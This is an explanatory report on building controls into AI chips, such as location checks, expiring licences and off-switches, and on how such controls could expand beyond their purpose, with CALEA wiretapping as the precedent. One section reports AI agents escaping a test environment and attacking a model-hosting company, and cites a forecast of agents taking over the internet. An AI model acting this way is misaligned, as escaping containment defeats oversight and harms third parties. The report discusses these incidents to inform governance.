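# Function creep in AI chip controls built before they are needed

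## What controls could be built into AI chips, and why build them before they are needed?

Chip-level controls are features in an AI chip, its firmware or its companion software that let someone check or restrict what the chip does after it is sold. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for training and running AI models, usually a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU). Some researchers and lawmakers want these chips to have controls such as location checks, expiring operating licences or remote shut-off, so that governments have them ready if a severe AI crisis comes. Building them creates a risk of function creep, the gradual and contestable expansion of a system beyond the purpose people accepted it for. Governments might use controls meant for emergencies to apply trade pressure or sanctions, and chip makers might use them to tie customers to their products.

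### Why chips are a point of control

Data, algorithms and trained models are digital files, so anyone with a copy can make another. Chips are physical goods, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make them easier to govern. They are detectable, because a large training run needs a building full of them and a great deal of electricity. They are excludable, because a government can keep them from a buyer. They are also quantifiable, because the number of operations a chip performs is a rough measure of what a developer can do with it.

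Only a few companies also make the most advanced chips. According to Ansari, in 2023 the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominated the manufacture of the most advanced logic chips, Samsung and Intel were the only other producers, and fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips below the 14-nanometre generation. A rule that binds a handful of companies therefore covers nearly every advanced chip, at least until China's investment in its own factories succeeds.

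The United States already uses this leverage through export controls, which are rules that let certain goods or technology leave a country, or reach certain users, only with a government licence. An export licence often sets conditions on who may use the goods and where. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls on AI chips. These controls have restricted sales to China since October 2022.

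BIS cannot reliably track chips after they are sold. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a case of 2,400 smuggled chips. The smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy them from a reseller, ran them temporarily in a Malaysian data centre to avoid raising inspectors' suspicions, and then sent them to China. A shell company can be registered in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, but investigators can take years to expose it and add it to the official blacklist.

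### How the controls work

All the controls below depend on cryptographic keys. The maker fuses a secret key into the chip, and the chip signs its messages with that key so that a remote party can check that they came from that chip. The chip also accepts a licence, command or firmware update only if it carries the right signature. The keyholder is whoever holds the keys used to make those signatures.

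Ansari grades 20 mechanisms by readiness: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. The four grades are currently deployable, near-term (needs engineering work but no new research), requires R&D (plausible but without a working prototype), and speculative. The grades are one author's reading of the literature published up to April 2026. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

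Location verification by signal delay gives the keyholder a chip's rough position. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and the elapsed time. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than half the elapsed time multiplied by the speed of light. Singapore and Shenzhen are about 2,600 kilometres apart, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot answer a server in Singapore in less than about 17 milliseconds. A smuggler who claims that the chip is in Malaysia cannot make the reply arrive any sooner, only delay it. GPS is a poor substitute, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, because its signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

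The keyholder learns what region the chip is in but nothing about the work on it, and the check does not prevent anything by itself. Researchers have demonstrated it on the H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Cost estimates differ, though none is large. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. Transformer reports an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

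Ansari graded the software version near-term, but that grade is now out of date. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool estimates location partly from communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, would legally require location tracking of exported chips.

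Remote attestation lets a chip prove cryptographically to a distant party its identity and what firmware or software it is running. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the maker's signature. It then produces a signed report of what it has loaded, which the distant party compares with a list of approved versions. This basic form shows which chip is answering and whether anyone has altered its software. A more ambitious form would use a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of the processor, to prove facts about a training run, such as the amount of computation or the dataset, without revealing the data itself. Attestation does not halt a chip, but the distant party can require a good report before providing something else, such as an update or access to a service.

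Basic attestation is on the market. Google uses it to check the chips in its own data centres, and Nvidia's fleet software uses it on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Attestation's designers wanted to protect cloud customers from one another and from intruders, not to police an owner who physically has the chip. Ansari therefore rates attestation as near-term where it builds on these commercial products, and as "requires R&D" where it would have to withstand a state that physically holds the hardware.

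An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission, and the chip stops or slows down without a valid one. A security module on the chip stores the licence and counts down either time or operations performed. To keep the chip running normally, the keyholder must issue a new licence before the count reaches zero, and the module must verify its signature. In a design from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, a GPU with a lapsed licence drops to 1% of its computing performance. Ansari compares this with Intel On Demand, a commercial product in which Intel switches on chip features for a fee. The keyholder needs to see only which chip is due for renewal and, if the licence counts operations, how much computing it has done. But the keyholder can stop the chip altogether by not renewing its licence.

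How quickly that happens depends on the length of the licence. The CNAS working paper says that such licensing does not imply a remote shutdown at will, does not advocate one, and says that issuing a licence could require the consent of several governments and companies. These are fair points, but a one-day licence differs only slightly from an off-switch, whereas a one-year licence gives the owner time to argue or to move work elsewhere. The keyholder chooses the term unless something in the design prevents it. Hardware that could enforce such licences against a determined owner still falls under "requires R&D". The H100 has counters for operations and data transfers, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner can get at them through the firmware.

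Limits on the links between chips are meant to stop only large-scale training. Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a chip that can communicate quickly only with a fixed group of other chips is still good for smaller jobs but of little use in a giant cluster. One version, which arose from a BIS request for comment, would hold traffic outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. The limits give the keyholder no information. In the CNAS working paper's version, however, the exporter can update the limits after the sale and so could tighten them.

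Ansari rates limits inside the chip as speculative, and they may also be becoming less useful. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Ansari also found no analysis of what limit would block frontier training without blocking legitimate scientific computing.

An off-switch lets the keyholder shut down the chip, and it need not send the keyholder any information. The most detailed design, by compute security researcher James Petrie, would spread thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential piece of its logic. Every block needs regular authorisation, and when that runs out, the block halts its piece of logic and the chip fails. An owner would have to defeat many blocks to bypass the off-switch. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million of the H100's 80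 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent, although Ansari thinks defences against physical attack would require more. Under a related proposal, tampering with the chip would burn out microscopic fuses and permanently disable it.

Nobody has manufactured either design or tested it against such attacks, and Nvidia has said its chips contain no kill switches. Ansari rates off-switches as "requires R&D". Ansari gives remote disablement the same rating on technical grounds but rates it "speculative" on political grounds, because many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign power could turn off.

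Most of the mechanisms closest to use monitor chips, while most of those that can stop a chip are years away. Ansari matches location tracking and attestation to enforcement between rival states, and off-switches and on-chip metering to a future treaty. US export control is an existing example of the first kind of enforcement, though it is one-sided. A programme that governments fund to prepare for a crisis would therefore deliver its trade-enforcement parts first.

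### The case for building early

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) was the first full statement of the idea of installing controls before they are needed. It proposed a hardened security module on all high-performance data-centre AI chips, to be introduced in stages. Firmware updates would first add an early form of operating licence to exported chips. Makers would then make the hardware tamper-evident, so that an occasional inspection would reveal interference. Later generations would move towards full tamper-proofing, which would reduce the need for inspections. Once the features were in place, they "need not be used immediately".

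Building the controls early is a form of insurance, needed because new hardware takes years to develop and spread. CNAS estimated that development would take 18 months to four years. Ansari adds four more years for the new chips to become widespread, since chips already in use will lack the controls until their owners replace them. On those figures, if work began at the end of 2026, the controls would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari also expects the concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes a mandate possible, to erode at some point between about 2032 and 2036, so in the pessimistic case the work is already late.

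A crisis might allow far less time. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is a personal forecast, not based on measurement, and Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. But the insurance argument doesn't depend on the exact timing, because even two years' warning would be too short to design a new security module and install it in most of the world's data centres.

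Demand for such an option is now broad. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July by employees of the leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development, though it does not call for a slowdown now. More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, argued that nobody can reliably build such capabilities during a crisis (The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*). Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he would rather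 have a plan than panic (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

But the statement never mentions chips, and other tools exist. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours pacing, argues that Washington could make American companies slow down today with almost no preparation, using auditors with deep access inside the companies. Preparation would make this cheaper and more effective, but it need not involve new hardware. The insurance argument is therefore weaker for American companies at home than for chips in countries that would not admit such auditors, or for an agreement between governments that do not trust each other's reports.

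Not every control needs a long lead time. A firmware update can add location checks to many existing chips, and Transformer cites one estimate that a systematic rollout could take as little as six months. The argument for starting years ahead applies to hardened licences and off-switches, which are also the controls that give a keyholder the most power.

Even when a control is unused, whoever holds its keys could use it for any purpose that the law and the hardware allow. In 2024 CNAS named export enforcement as an especially promising early use and international AI agreements as a later one, so preparing for a crisis was not the only purpose proposed. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that he hoped the tools would not become sprawling or excessive, The Decoder reported. Whether they do depends largely on who else would want these powers once they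 exist.

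## What is function creep, and why does a ready-made control attract new uses?

*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data. Critics of databases and surveillance had used the term for years without defining it. Koops counted hundreds of publications a year that used it and found none that analysed it.

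### What the definition requires

A system's proper activity is what people expect it to do, which is narrower than everything it could do. A teaching page on digital ethics, *function creep*, gives the example of a hammer, whose function is still to hit nails even if somebody uses it as a weapon. The proper activity of a chip-level control is whatever governments, chip makers and buyers accepted it for. That may be hard to identify, because they may have accepted it for different reasons.

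A transformative change is a change in kind rather than degree. If the keyholder doubled the number of servers that check where chips are, the checks would become more precise but their purpose would stay the same. If the keyholder used the checks to decide which countries' data centres receive software updates, they would serve a new purpose.

"Imperceptibly" describes the overall transformation. Everyone may see each step and still miss the overall change, because each step looks like a modest extension of the one before. Koops notes that "creep" suggests invisibility and stealth as well as slowness.

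A contestable change is one people could reasonably object to, whether or not it turns out to be wrong. Koops uses contestability to separate creep from innovation, which also gives systems new functions. In creep, the people responsible do not sufficiently acknowledge that the change is transformative, so the discussion it calls for does not happen. Anyone who complains of function creep is therefore partly asking for that discussion.

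Koops was writing about data-processing systems, which include most chip controls because they work by exchanging and checking signed messages. An off-switch is a less clear case because its main effect is to stop a machine.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) adds a further condition, describing creep as expansion beyond a system's mandate "without an explicit decision". That condition is too strict for chip controls, because a keyholder always has to decide to sign a new command or change a rule on a server. But there may be no open decision about the change of purpose.

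The same paper distinguishes creep from drift, in which a system keeps its overall role but the emphasis shifts towards one part of it. Suppose a chip maker offers a monitoring service to help owners look after their machines, and over time the monitoring focuses more on whether the owners are breaking rules. That would be drift, and it could happen before the service gained any new function.

### Five kinds of expansion

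A control can expand beyond its original purpose in at least five ways. The list below is meant for comparing cases and does not come from Koops or any other published work.

| Kind of expansion | What changes | A hypothetical example in chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| New purposes | The reason for using the control | A government uses anti-smuggling location checks to gain leverage in a tariff dispute |
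| New targets | The people, companies or countries it covers | Checks on buyers in known smuggling hubs spread to buyers in allied countries |
| New users | Who operates the control or sees its data | Tax inspectors gain access to location records that an export agency collected |
| New powers | What the control can do | A service that reports a chip's location gains the ability to slow the chip down |
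| Compulsion | Whether owners may refuse | An optional service becomes a condition of sale |

A single change may belong in several rows. Governments introduced driving licences for road safety, and when licences became everyday proof of identity, they gained a new purpose and new users, such as banks and landlords. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes an identity system for AI agents in China, warns of new targets. An authority allowed to trace an agent's owner in cases of serious crime could start tracing people over administrative infractions and civil disputes. The paper calls this a governance risk that the technical protocol cannot solve, because tracing works the same way whatever the reason.

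Some of these expansions are much easier than others. Adding purposes, targets or users may require only a different rule on a server or a longer list of names, while adding powers often requires new hardware. Making a control compulsory requires leverage, which may come from a law or from a seller whose customers have no other supplier.

The table lists expansions, which may or may not be function creep. That depends on whether the expansion changed the system in kind and whether anyone openly acknowledged the change.

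### What does not count

A use that the designers announced at the start is not creep. CNAS openly proposed export enforcement as a use, so a government that uses location checks against smugglers is following a published plan. The same use would be creep if a legislature had approved the checks after hearing only about AI emergencies.

*Purpose and Function Creep by Design* (Wisman, 2013) stretches the term to cover plans of this sort. Wisman asks whether the European Union's support for the internet of things (everyday objects connected to a network) amounts to creep by design, partly because such devices let authorities exercise control from a distance. But a purpose that the designers had all along is not a change, so if they hid it, it would be more accurate to accuse them of concealment than of function creep.

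When a legislature debates and adopts a new use, that use has had the discussion that Koops finds missing. The law may be bad, but its opponents had the chance to fight it. Courts may still have to decide whether an old law covers a new use. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* proposes a test for smart-city systems in which judges look at the original legal basis, the nature of the new use and whether a statute authorises it. They would also look at limits on access to the data, how long officials keep it, the effect on people's rights, and who oversees the system.

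A break-in by outsiders is a security failure rather than function creep. A thief who steals the signing keys and shuts down a thousand chips does great damage, but the purpose for which people accepted the control has not changed. The remedies also differ, because better security does not restrain a keyholder who is free to choose new uses. This distinction matters for the wiretapping capability in phone networks. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* likewise treats secret collusion between the tracing authority and a company as a separate risk from creep.

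Many second uses are harmless. If a data-centre company used location checks to find a mislaid crate of chips, hardly anyone would object to the new purpose. Health researchers in sub-Saharan Africa use mobile-phone records to study how people move. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* counts this as function creep, but says that ethical worries usually concern new uses that are less benign than the original, often involving a shift from care to control. The same phone data could help officials track and prevent unwanted migration. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, calls creep an inherent feature of innovation, but one that carries privacy risks.

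### Three hard cases

Prescription drug monitoring programmes are US state databases that record prescriptions of controlled drugs. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes their expansion as function creep. According to the paper, they began as healthcare tools for prescribers and were later connected to pharmacy boards across the country. State laws then expressly gave the police access, and in many places the databases are now used for criminal investigations.

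By this measure, the programmes gained new users and a new purpose, but whether that was function creep depends on how each legislature made the change. It was not creep if legislators openly debated turning medical records into criminal evidence and the critics lost. It was creep if they added the police to a list of authorised users as a technical amendment, because they never discussed the change of purpose, even though the law was explicit. The same kind of database may therefore have undergone function creep in one state and not in another.

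Eurodac, the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, raises a similar difficulty. *The Impact of EURODAC in EU Migration Law* (Queiroz, 2019) argues that recent and proposed amendments to the database's rules help blur the differences in how the EU treats asylum seekers, irregular migrants and criminals. The EU makes such amendments through public legislation, so no single one fits Koops's definition well, but a series of them can fit it by adding up to a change that nobody ever voted on as a whole.

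In the last case, the system itself did not change. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, keeps biometric data on aid recipients in a database called SCOPE. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data firm with ties to US intelligence, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and punish them. The programme said that Palantir had no access to the personal data. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz still counts the case as function creep, because the mere possibility of a new use had put people in danger. Kornweitz concludes that function creep is how such systems normally operate, since their makers build them to be repurposed.

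Koops's narrower definition is more useful here. If the possibility of a new use counted as function creep, every remotely controllable chip would be an example from the start, and the term would no longer separate controls that stayed within their purpose from those that did not. But Kornweitz is right that suspicion alone has effects. A foreign buyer who expects a control to be put to new uses may look for another supplier years before that happens.

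### Why a second use is cheap

Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2003) gives the fullest account of how one decision leads to another. Volokh defines a slippery slope as a situation where decision A, which you may like, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. A and B need not resemble each other, and even a clear line between them protects you only if the people who decide later draw it in the same place.

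One mechanism is the cost-lowering slope, which Volokh illustrates with street cameras. A city proposes cameras that reuse their tapes every day and have no face recognition. Suppose that 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want only these basic cameras, and 60% would like cameras with face recognition and a permanent archive. Suppose also that 30% of each pro-camera group think any scheme costs too much. The basic cameras then win with 14% plus 42%, or 56% of the vote. If the city had proposed face recognition and an archive at the outset, only the 42% would have voted for it. A few years later, the cameras are up and adding these features costs nothing extra, so no one objects to the cost and the addition passes with 60%.

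The people who wanted basic cameras and nothing more have lost, even though no voter has changed their mind about surveillance. Their only choice from the start was between no cameras and cameras that might lead to face recognition. Volokh mentions two ways to prevent face recognition: a constitutional bar, or cameras deliberately made incompatible with the technology it needs.

The same logic applies to an agency weighing costs and benefits. Suppose a control costs 100 to build, in any unit, and using it to enforce sanctions costs 5 and is worth 30. Nobody would build the control for that use alone, because the total cost would be 105. But a government that has already built it for a crisis cannot get the 100 back, so it compares 30 with 5 and comes out 25 ahead by enforcing sanctions. Any other use that costs 5 to run and is worth more than 5 but less than 105 would likewise justify using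 an existing control but not building one.

Several such uses together can also affect whether anyone builds the control. Four uses that each yield 25 cover the construction cost, and a fifth produces a surplus. This gives agencies with everyday uses in mind a reason to support a crisis programme from the beginning, and its sponsors a reason to welcome them.

The result also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose that using the control for sanctions drives foreign customers away and costs chip makers 40. The country as a whole then loses 15 (30 − 5 − 40 = −15). An agency that answers only for its own budget and mission still counts a gain of 30 and a cost of 5, so it goes ahead.

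Real systems have followed this pattern. Volokh cites the legal scholar Peter Swire on Social Security numbers, which the US government introduced with an assurance that they would not become national identity numbers. Once the government had paid for the numbering system, it was tempting to use the numbers for many other purposes. In 1942, when Congress was considering withholding income tax from wages, the National Lawyers Guild warned that taxes that are easy to collect tend to be just as easy to extend.

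An existing chip control can be cheap to put to a new use. A control that governments keep for emergencies sits unused most of the time, and a firmware update can apply a new rule to a large share of the chips already in use. The running cost is not always small, however. A location check costs little to repeat, but a government that wanted to enforce licences against owners who tamper with their chips might have to pay for inspections for as long as the rule lasted.

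An earlier decision can make later ones easier as well as less expensive. Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal power a measure would give the government, and what else these would make easier. In the main example, gun registration, the police could use the register to find which homes to search if the government later banned guns. The register may also provide the probable cause that American judges require to issue a search warrant.

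With a register of AI chips and their owners, a sanctions agency would not have to find them itself. An office that had run licences smoothly for a few hundred exported chips would also have answered many of the doubts about running them for millions. Volokh makes the same point about school vouchers, where a small programme that works can win over voters who opposed a large one only because they feared officials would bungle it.

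A control's failure can also lead to expansion, especially to new powers. *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022), an instalment of the article on Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, uses the example of a marijuana ban. Some people would rather have no ban, but once there is one they prefer strict enforcement to a law that everybody ignores. Location checks could produce the same reaction. They would show an export agency that chips were in the wrong country without giving it a way to stop them, and people who had doubted the export rule might then support a control that did.

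### Changed attitudes and small steps

Other slippery slopes work by changing what people think is normal. Volokh suggests that gun registration could lead people to see gun ownership as a privilege that the government grants and may withdraw. Laws can shift attitudes even when officials rarely enforce them, as bans on smoking in public places have done. A chip owner who must renew an operating licence every year might similarly come to see running the chip as something done by permission, even if the keyholder had never refused a renewal. The owner would then see a new condition on renewal as an adjustment to an existing arrangement.

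The political theorist Langdon Winner described reverse adaptation, in which people change their goals to suit the means they have. Koops considers function creep closely related. For example, an agency that can locate every exported chip may begin to define its problems as ones that location data can solve.

Small changes get through because busy people reasonably ignore them and, Volokh adds, because anyone who fights a modest proposal risks looking like an extremist. A series of such changes can still lead to a result that nobody would have accepted as a single change. This comes closest to what Koops means by an imperceptible transformation, whereas a cost-lowering slope can operate openly.

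These mechanisms are not equally convincing. Volokh lists six routes from gun registration to confiscation but finds only two "fairly plausible": the lower cost of searches and the legal power to carry them out. Changed attitudes and small steps are not among them. Costs are also easier to check in advance, since anyone can ask what a second use would cost with and without the control, whereas a change of attitude shows up only after it has happened.

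### The ratchet after a crisis

Function creep does not require an emergency. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs studied how emergencies affect the growth of American government. Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, summarises the pattern as a ratchet with five phases: normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. Governments give up some powers during retrenchment, but they still keep more than they would have had without the crisis.

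The ratchet effect is measured against the earlier trend, not the earlier level. Suppose a government's size and power, on some index, would have grown from 100 to 110 over a decade without a crisis. Instead, a crisis pushes the index to 150, and afterwards it settles at 125. The ratchet effect is 15 points, because 10 of the 25 points of growth would have happened anyway.

Several things keep the powers from shrinking back. Some emergency agencies survive, perhaps under a new name, some emergency laws stay in force, and courts treat crisis rulings as precedents. The public also gets used to a larger role for government. Econlib's *Government Growth* cites New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. Similarly, a government that required licences for all large clusters of chips during an AI emergency might later exempt domestic companies but keep the requirement for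 foreign ones.

Higgs also explains why officials adopt ready-made measures in a crisis. Frightened people demand action, usually without saying what kind, and officials use plans that already exist. In Higgs's account, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 was mostly a collection of provisions the Justice Department had long wanted, and the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 was mostly a collection of subsidy schemes farm lobbies had long sought. During a crisis, groups that normally block one another's proposals let them all pass together.

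Supporters of chip controls also want a system built before it is needed, and on Higgs's account other people will have plans for it too. If an agency had wanted to use the system for sanctions in quieter years but met resistance, that resistance would be weakest just as the system came into use.

Higgs writes as a committed critic of big government, and even sympathetic accounts acknowledge limits to the ratchet. Econlib says that governments reversed much of their wartime expansion when the world wars ended. The Mercatus Center, in a tribute to Higgs's work, points out that in this framework a crisis is not enough by itself to expand government, because the ideological climate may check the government or encourage it. The effect is also hard to measure, since nobody can observe how a government would have grown without the crisis.

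### When the slide does not happen

Volokh's own article gives good reasons to doubt slippery-slope arguments. Slippery slopes would be unlikely if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time for politics and simply preferred the option nearest their own position, because a measure that was unpopular before the first step would still be unpopular after it. Volokh says this picture of voters is often a sensible first approximation. Lowering a proposal's cost does not help it if most people dislike it for other reasons.

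A first step can also make the next one less likely. Gun registration might provoke gun-rights groups to fight harder, or work so badly that supporters lose faith in gun control. Similarly, a chip-tracking scheme that wrongly flagged several large customers as smugglers could weaken support for stronger controls.

Even when one policy follows another, it is hard to show that the first caused the second. Gun confiscation followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia. Volokh thinks registration probably made confiscation easier, but says nobody can be sure it was a cause. For the same reason, he decided not to base his article on case studies.

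The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* cites a Princeton health official who said in 1993, when the concern was minors' access to cigarette machines, that there was no slippery slope to a total ban on smoking in public places. The official's commission later enacted such a ban for restaurants, taverns and other public places. But attitudes to smoking were changing in many places, so the ban might have come anyway.

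Predictions of creep also far outnumber studies that check them. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of research on the COVID-19 pandemic, found 30 authors who raised the danger of creep. They were largely speculating, and cited earlier cases such as the surveillance that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Well-known cases are a poor guide to how often creep happens, because few people write about databases that are only used for their original purpose.

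Too much fear of slippery slopes can defeat a measure that most people consider good, because some of its natural supporters are afraid of what might follow. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. Societies accept many first steps that carry some risk. Volokh's example is the creation of police departments, which eventually led to a police state in some countries.

A prediction of function creep deserves weight only if it includes a mechanism and a beneficiary. "Governments will abuse chip controls" has neither, and no evidence could count against it. A more specific prediction is that a sanctions agency will ask for access to location records because the servers already exist and the records would save its investigators time. That prediction would be wrong if the records were too imprecise for the agency's purposes, or if a law denied the agency access and courts enforced it.

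## What happened to the wiretapping capabilities that phone networks were made to build?

The nearest precedent for chip-level controls is lawful intercept, the wiretapping capability that the law requires telephone and internet carriers to build into their networks. In the United States, the requirement dates from 1994, when Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Carriers had to install the capability throughout their networks, even though the police would tap only a tiny share of customers. Over the next twelve years, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) won extra wiretapping features, and a regulator extended the requirement to internet carriers.

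### What carriers had to build

Investigators could originally tap a phone by finding the copper wires that ran to a suspect's home, even though telephone companies had not designed their networks for wiretapping. Mobile phones, call forwarding and digital switching made this harder, and the FBI gave Congress 183 examples of authorised surveillance that technology had hindered. In *CALEA Implementation*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Dempsey (1997) compared that figure with the tens of thousands of surveillance operations between 1992 and 1994. The most common problem, 30% of the total, was that mobile networks could not handle enough taps at once. Dempsey had helped to draft the law (CALEA) as a congressional lawyer, but by 1997 he worked for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group that was fighting the FBI over it.

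The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) gave U.S. carriers four duties. A carrier must be able to isolate one customer's calls for an agency that has a court order or other lawful authority. It must be able to supply "call-identifying information", the dialling and signalling data that show a call's origin, direction, destination or termination. It must be able to deliver both to a place outside its premises. It must do all this unobtrusively and protect any communications that the agency has no authority to intercept. These duties apply wherever compliance is "reasonably achievable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, and a carrier that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to $10,000 a day.

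The law also required carriers to have spare capacity. The Attorney General had to tell them how many taps agencies expected to run at once, and set a higher maximum that carriers must be able to reach quickly. According to Dempsey, the FBI's first proposal, in October 1995, seemed to require enough capacity in major cities to monitor up to 1% of customer lines simultaneously, or 10,000 lines in a city with a million. American judges approved 1,154 wiretaps nationwide in 1994, although the capacity also had to cover devices that record only the numbers dialled. The FBI withdrew the proposal after widespread criticism.

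### What Congress was told

Supporters presented the law as a way to keep existing powers working. The House Judiciary Committee promised that agencies would get "no more and no less access to information" than before, a line the federal appeals court in Washington quoted in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000). Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, testified that the aim was to preserve wiretapping as it had existed since 1968. He also said that the FBI had "no intent whatsoever" of using the law to obtain tracking information about mobile phones. Dempsey recalled that phone tracking had caused strong opposition to the bill and that the FBI was eager to remove the issue from the debate.

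Congress wrote several limits into the law. No law enforcement agency may require a specific design or forbid a carrier from adopting a new feature. The industry writes the technical standards, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, may change them only if someone shows that they are deficient. A carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. An employee of the carrier must take part in activating any tap on its switching premises.

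The law also excluded "information services", a category that covers stored files, electronic publishing and electronic messaging. This was a concession, because the FBI's earlier proposal had applied to every form of communication, including all computer networks, according to a memorandum in the U.S. Senate's *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal* (1992).

Of the five kinds of expansion, CALEA itself was an example of compulsion, because it made the ability to wiretap, previously an accident of network design, a legal requirement. It was not function creep, since Congress held hearings on the change and voted for it.

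### Phone locations and the punch list

Investigators need a wiretap warrant to listen to calls. A judge must find probable cause that the suspect is involved in a listed crime, and that ordinary methods have failed or would be futile or dangerous. Investigators need only a pen register order to collect the numbers a suspect dials, which requires an officer to certify that the information is likely to be relevant to an investigation. Much of the early dispute over CALEA was about what counted as call-identifying information, because investigators could get so much of it under the weaker standard.

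One such fight was over location. The industry's technical standard, published in December 1997, required carriers to report which antenna a mobile phone was using at the start and end of each call. This was a new power, which Freeh had said three years earlier he was not seeking. Dempsey said that carriers included the requirement under FBI pressure and never agreed that the law called for it.

The bill printed on 4 October 1994 in the House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994) excluded a subscriber's physical location from the definition of call-identifying information. It also barred agencies from getting location with a pen register order alone. The law enacted three weeks later contained only the second provision. The deletion may have been a concession to the FBI, or a drafter may have been removing what looked like a duplicate. The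 FCC argued from the remaining provision that Congress would not have restricted access to location data under pen register orders unless such data counted as call-identifying information. The definition in the earlier bill would have defeated that argument.

The FCC also argued that giving the police location was nothing new, because they could usually tell from a landline number where the phone was. This is only partly convincing, since a landline stays at one address, while a series of antenna records can show where someone went during the day. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless upheld the requirement. Access to location was still limited, however. The Justice Department conceded that a pen register order was not enough to obtain it, and the FCC refused a New York Police Department proposal to pinpoint phones throughout a call by comparing signals from several antennas.

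The FBI and the Justice Department also asked for nine features that the industry standard lacked, which became known as the punch list. In 1999 the FCC granted four in full and two in part, and refused three. The four granted in full were all new powers. One would give agencies every digit a caller pressed after a call connected. These digits might be a second phone number, dialled through a calling-card service, or a bank account number, a voicemail password or a prescription number. The other three would reveal who joined or left a conference call, how a suspect used services such as call forwarding, and what tones and message alerts the network sent to the suspect's phone.

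Software suppliers expected to earn $916 million from the basic standard and $414 million more from the punch list, an increase of 45%. The FCC compared the cost of each punch-list feature with the total the industry had already accepted, and found that none was "so exorbitant" that it had to be left out. This is a variant of the cost-lowering slope, in which the first decision made the extras look modest without reducing their price. When the judges asked whether an increase of 90% would have been too much, the FCC's lawyer could only reply that it was a matter of drawing lines.

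In 2000 the court struck down the four features because the FCC had not explained why a call-waiting tone, for example, should count as the "origin" of a call, or how its order met the law's requirement for cost-effective methods. The FCC's lawyer admitted that it had done little more about the privacy of dialled digits than "hand wringing and worrying". But the court left open whether CALEA could cover the features. The FCC gave a fuller explanation in its *Order on Remand* (2002) and reinstated all four, with a deadline of 30 June 2002. The original deadline was 30 September 2001, so the FBI's defeat in court had delayed the features by nine months.

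### From telephones to the internet

In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to decide whether CALEA covered newer services. The FCC ruled the following year that the law covered broadband internet access and internet telephony that connects with the ordinary phone network. The ruling extended CALEA to new targets and made wiretapping capabilities compulsory for the companies that provided these services.

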